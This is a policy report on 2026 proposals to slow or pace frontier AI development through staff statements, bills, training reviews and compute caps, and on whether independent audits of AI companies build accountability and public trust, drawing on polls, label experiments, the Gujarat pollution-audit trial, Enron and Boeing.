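On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, staff at AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later had 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

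The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They believe competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

The signatories do not ask for an immediate slowdown, licences, a new regulator or a limit on the size of training runs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's help, but did not want a pause.

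This restraint helped to attract support. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He also cites a launch-day count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories are a small minority of staff, but unusually senior. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. He doubts that security measures or oversight could hold back an AI system that was rapidly improving itself.

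The tools the signatories asked for would have to include a way to see and stop large training runs. A licence is one such tool, but a signatory could support the statement and still oppose licences.

### Proposals from the autumn

By September, ControlAI was promoting a different approach in Britain. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would criminalise developing an AI system able to neutralise or get around the armed forces, police or government, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It would not require a licence for training, but ministers would prescribe precautions, such as filtering data and not rewarding dangerous skills. They could also suspend a developer's work, and in an emergency they could do so even if the developer had broken no rule.

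With general rules like these, officials don't have to forecast what each new model will do. But the precautions must aim to prevent any material improvement in skills such as independent hacking, and better general models tend to be better at hacking. If strictly enforced, the rules could therefore stop most frontier training in Britain. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that private members' bills without government backing rarely become law, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

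In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage. This would give it leverage over the companies, but any delay in setting up the agency would extend the pause.

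*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company could start training unless officials stepped in, whereas under ControlAI's plan it would have to wait for their approval.

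### When training "begins"

All of these rules depend on knowing when training starts, which is getting harder to determine. A developer may run hundreds of small experiments before the large run, then keep improving the same model for months. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under ControlAI's threshold, and adds 2 × 10^24 a few months later to make it better at long tasks. The model crosses the threshold halfway through this additional training. A licensing law would need to count all the computation that goes into a model and require an application before the total crosses the threshold.

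AI-run research makes it even harder to say when training begins. If AI agents choose the experiments, write the code and generate data for the next model, much of the important work happens before anyone submits a training plan. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Reviewers could test the new model during that time. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short.

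Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. A 60-to-90-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Putting off one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the second figure is slightly too low. If the estimates are roughly right, waiting for a training licence does little for safety by itself, so the benefit has to come from what reviewers find and the conditions they impose.

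*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes an approach that doesn't require defining when training starts. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The government could then cap the share used for research to make models more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for this research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year.

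An auditor would still have to distinguish research on capabilities from research on safety, even though much work serves both. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they reserve for safety. Rivals could then copy anything that made models more capable, which would remove much of the reason to cheat. A cap also doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous, so it could supplement a review of training but not replace it.

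### Objections and replies

A scientist with a modest cluster might need a compute licence under ControlAI's plan, though few academic projects would come near the training threshold. The plan's ban on AI systems improving other AI systems would affect more research, because it applies to models of any size. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. Read literally, the ban might cover these uses.

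American courts would be suspicious of any rule that stopped people publishing research. Requiring a licence to run a very large computation would probably be easier to defend, because it restricts computing rather than publication, but the regulator would have to avoid using the licence to control what researchers write. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law first. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a comprehensive system for licensing the creation of frontier models would likely need substantial new legislation.

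A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into 13 parts, each below ControlAI's threshold. If every part continues training the same model, adding up their computation would show that the run exceeds the threshold. Spreading the work over many sites would not help the developer much either. The run needs about 50,000 H100 chips, so it would take some 500 sites to keep each below the limit for a compute licence.

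Adding up the computation would not catch a company that trained several specialised models and had them work together. The cloud company's records would still show one customer buying an unusual amount of computing power, unless the customer used front companies. Moving the whole training run abroad would be simpler, since ControlAI's British bill would not cover activities wholly outside the United Kingdom.

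**Rival countries.** Amodei argues against a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and would find less worth stealing. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months, so it could keep its lead while slowing research if it goes on using AI widely. The argument weakens if China gets many more chips.

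This objection matters more the longer a review takes. If Lifland's estimates are close, a six-week review that lets other research continue would shorten the United States' lead very little. A slowdown of many years, which he thinks safety requires, would outlast that lead and so would probably need China's agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose such an agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and verify that members complied.

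Refusing a licence is harder to defend than a short delay, because a foreign developer could train a similar model anyway. Until other countries have comparable rules, a regulator will be under pressure to approve almost every training run, and will have influence mainly through the security, checks and stopping points it can require as conditions of approval.

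## Whether independent review brings accountability and public trust

People who want outside review of AI, whether through voluntary audits or training licences, usually expect two benefits. Companies will have to answer for the safety of their models, and the public will have good reason to trust them. Brundage and colleagues want this trust to be "well-calibrated", so that people trust a company as much as its conduct deserves and no more. The argument has five steps:

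- The public cannot check a company's safety claims.
- Companies have reasons to overstate those claims.
- An independent expert can check them and will report honestly.
- A bad finding has consequences for the company.
- Public trust then follows real safety, rising when models get safer and falling when they don't.

The events of 2026 support the points about secrecy and motive. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report could not have known how unsure the company was about its research speed before METR compared the public version with the private one. The rest of the argument needs evidence from elsewhere. Surveys and experiments with product labels provide evidence about public trust. An experiment with factories in India tests whether paid experts report honestly and whether companies change in response to honest reports. Enron and Boeing show how expert checks and their consequences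 can fail.

### Worry about AI and support for review

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. Nearly two-thirds said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April how much regulation AI should face, 48 per cent chose "much more" and 27 per cent chose "somewhat more".

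Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that Americans were less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level.

People who distrust companies do not always trust government. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 American survey in which people trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted government institutions less than technology companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. Scientific organisations and national regulators took the top three places, and AI companies came fourth. Scientists ranked highly in both surveys, though the questions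 differed.

The most direct evidence on whom the public wants to test AI comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72 per cent of adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48 per cent wanted the government to, and 37 per cent wanted each company to. These figures total 157 per cent, so many people must have chosen more than one tester. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development.

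"Independent experts" is an attractive phrase, and respondents may have pictured university scientists. They might feel differently about a consulting firm that the company chose and paid. The figures also measure who people think should do the testing, not whether they think the law should require companies to accept it.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked about mandatory review by the federal government. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of 1,007 likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The poll ended the day before the government's order against Fable 5, so it can't show whether that order changed anyone's mind.

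| What AIPI asked | For stronger oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should government safety review before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required | 22% voluntary |
| Should there be a formal review before release, perhaps like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight? | 68% formal review | 20% light touch |
| Should the government or the companies lead on safety standards? | 62% government | 24% companies |
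| Do you support government safety testing? (after arguments from both sides) | 59% support | 23% oppose |
| Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed "off switch"? (no arguments given) | 86% agree | 6% disagree |

Majorities of Democrats (70 per cent), Republicans and independents (both 62 per cent) supported compulsory review. The wording probably matters, though, because respondents read that government testing could slow American AI before they gave their view of it, while the statement about an off switch included no objection. The policies also differ, so the wording can't explain the whole 27-point gap between those two answers. A politician should still expect support for compulsory review to be nearer 60 per cent than 86 once opponents start to campaign.

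### Why support for review is weak evidence about trust

People who want AI companies to undergo tests may still distrust them afterwards. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 30 per cent of those who wanted to keep safety rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56 per cent of those who wanted development to go as fast as possible. Distrust may be why people want rules, and Gallup did not ask them whether a good test result would change their minds.

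*SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a Gallup and SCSP survey of 3,152 adults in June, reports that people used AI more and felt they knew more about it than a year earlier, but that trust remained low and largely unchanged. The American and British governments had tested many models by then, but few people would have heard of that work, so the survey is a poor test of whether review can raise trust. It does weaken the commercial argument that companies need audits to win customers, because people evidently use products they distrust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found, in March, that use was rising while opinions soured.

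Review may also address the wrong worry. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) drew on polling of more than 10,000 Americans and included the reasons people gave, in their own words, for considering AI unsafe. The main ones were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. Outside review could help with the last two. But a chatbot could pass every test for biological weapons and still get facts wrong, and customers would notice those errors far more often than they would notice that a catastrophe hadn't happened.

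### Experiments with labels on AI products

Researchers have tested whether a mark of approval changes how people feel about an AI system. Most participants see a description of an imaginary system, with or without the mark, and rate how much they would trust it.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, particularly where a mistake would be serious. They eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked.

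de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments, the first with 128 volunteers, most of them living in Germany. A simple label raised trust and the intention to use a system, and a label that listed the principles behind it had a larger effect. People who had seen a labelled system then trusted unlabelled ones less. That would put pressure on companies to get certified, but it could also hurt a careful small developer that can't afford an audit.

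Other experiments found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from picking the analysis with the most striking result. Seals generally did not change trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted independent verification more than any other kind of seal but understood verification seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) lists two more studies in which labels had no effect on trust.

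The issuer's reputation could explain part of this disagreement. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party, and one interviewee wanted a central authority so that companies could not make up their own labels. Few members of the public have heard of METR or Apollo Research, so a new verifier's approval might do little for public trust at first, even if its work is good. More people would recognize a government seal at first, but people who distrust the government might discount it.

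None of these experiments shows that people trust safer systems more. Usually only the label changed, so any extra trust came from the label, and a lenient auditor's label might have raised trust just as much.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on whether auditors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of choosing and paying the auditors.

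They worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the state's two largest cities and assigned about half at random to the new system. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Each factory had to use the auditor that the researchers drew for it.
- **Fixed pay from a common pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory, whatever they found. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the estimated cost of taking the readings properly.
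- **Re-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per factory and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had placed nearly three-quarters of their readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

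Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, where their pay didn't depend on pleasing the factory and someone might check their work. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore can't explain the result.

The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives this as 28 per cent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

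The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened to close a factory, or cut off its power, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. For factories less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases. Honest reports changed the behaviour of the companies that risked these penalties.

The experiment therefore supports two steps of the argument, that experts can report honestly and that consequences make companies improve. It does not test public trust, because the reports went to the regulator, and it can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

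Gujarat adopted only part of the reform when it extended it across the state in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by the organisation that helped fund the study, found that four years later random assignment and fixed fees were in place but on-site re-checks were not. Two other Indian states studied the new system and decided against it.

### What would carry over to AI

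Unlike a pollution auditor, who measures a known substance against a legal limit, an AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure, and nobody has set a limit for deception or loss of control. A second team could rerun a biology test and compare the scores, but it would find it harder to show that the first team had interpreted them too generously. METR and Anthropic have disagreed more about interpretation than about numbers.

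In one respect, an AI model is easier to re-check than smoke or waste water, which change from day to day. A developer can save an exact copy of the model and its settings for a second team to test.

Random re-checks are less likely to catch dishonest AI auditors because there are few AI audits. If a regulator re-checks a random 20 per cent of an auditor's work, an auditor who falsifies ten factory readings has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every re-check (0.8^10). An AI evaluator who softens the findings of two audits has a 64 per cent chance (0.8^2). The regulator would therefore need to re-check some tests from every AI audit instead of repeating a few audits in full.

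Having a second team repeat some of the audit work would not cost much. If six developers each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work would add about $1.2 million to the annual cost.

### Enron and Boeing

Expert review can fail even when the expert sees the problem, because an expert whose income depends on the client may not report it honestly. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had access to the books and plenty of skilled staff. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. When Carl Bass, one of the firm's own specialists, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Investors relied on accounts that Andersen had approved until Enron collapsed in December 2001.

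Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Late in development, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the aircraft's nose down. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the software. No independent expert had properly checked the version that went into service.

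The FAA also acted too late. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash. An AI law could fail in the same way if evaluators reported a serious danger and officials let the model stay in use while the developer worked on a fix.

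### When review creates trust that a company has not earned

A certificate from a weak reviewer can be worse than none, because it may make people less careful. Gujarat's regulator already considered the old audits unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review, so they did not mislead it. Ordinary customers would find it much harder to tell that an auditor of AI systems was lenient. The robo-advisor paper describes a theory that labels raise trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness. If that is right, a lenient certificate would most help the least trustworthy products.

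However, people already place some trust in products that have no label. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, medium or high data security. People trusted the products more when the rating was higher. They trusted unlabeled products about as much as those rated medium, though they had no reason to. Banning labels would leave that unearned trust in place, whereas an accurate label can lower trust as well as raise it.

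A single pass mark can't do this, because a company that fails will not display it. A public rating would need several grades, and the law would have to make companies show the bad ones. The AI Assurance Levels would be unsuitable as a public rating, because customers could easily take "AAL-3" to mean a very safe company instead of a thorough audit.

Better labels would still depend on honest reviewers, and reformers have proposed several ways to protect them.

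If auditors are paid from a common fund, their next fee doesn't depend on a favourable report. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit-rating agencies that suggests why this matters. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with another paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. A common fund for AI would have very few contributors, so a developer could put pressure on the whole system by threatening to stop paying. The law would have to fix each company's share. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for a fund run by the regulator comes closest to this.

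**Random assignment.** Under the Illinois law, the EU's code and the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their own reviewers, which gives reviewers a reason to seem easy to work with, even if conflict-of-interest rules bar other ties to the company. Assigning reviewers purely at random would work badly for AI, because a hacking specialist might be given a biology audit. A regulator could instead pick at random from a short list of qualified teams for each kind of risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as they would at an AI company.

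Requiring a change of auditors every few years looks weak without independent assignment. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a factory for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common because the next auditor also wanted to be hired. Three former heads of America's financial regulator supported compulsory rotation after Enron, but Congress did not include it in its 2002 reforms. In AI, rotation would also lose scarce knowledge of how a developer works.

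*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that companies improve their practices when a failed audit could damage their reputation or cost them money. Publishing audit results would also let outsiders compare auditors and notice one that never finds problems, provided that redactions leave enough to judge. But people already use AI systems they distrust, so bad publicity alone may not change how a popular company behaves. Insurers and large business customers may react more strongly because they can make contracts depend on audit results.

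Publishing too many kinds of audit could also confuse people, so a common format would help. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites interviews with professional AI auditors (Lassiter and Fleischmann, 2024) suggesting that the variety of auditing methods can reduce users' trust in AI.

Auditors have a reason to be careful if they can be held liable for their mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly remove that reason by giving verifiers near-immunity. But penalties can also be severe enough to destroy an auditor. Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal reduced the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and losing a major evaluator would hurt the AI field even more. Capping damages or revoking the right to audit would punish carelessness without destroying the few teams able to do the work.

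Penalties deter only auditors who expect someone to discover a false report. Gujarat always had the authority to disqualify dishonest auditors, but it rarely had the evidence. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could provide such evidence about AI evaluators by repeating a sample of each evaluator's tests and publishing the differences.
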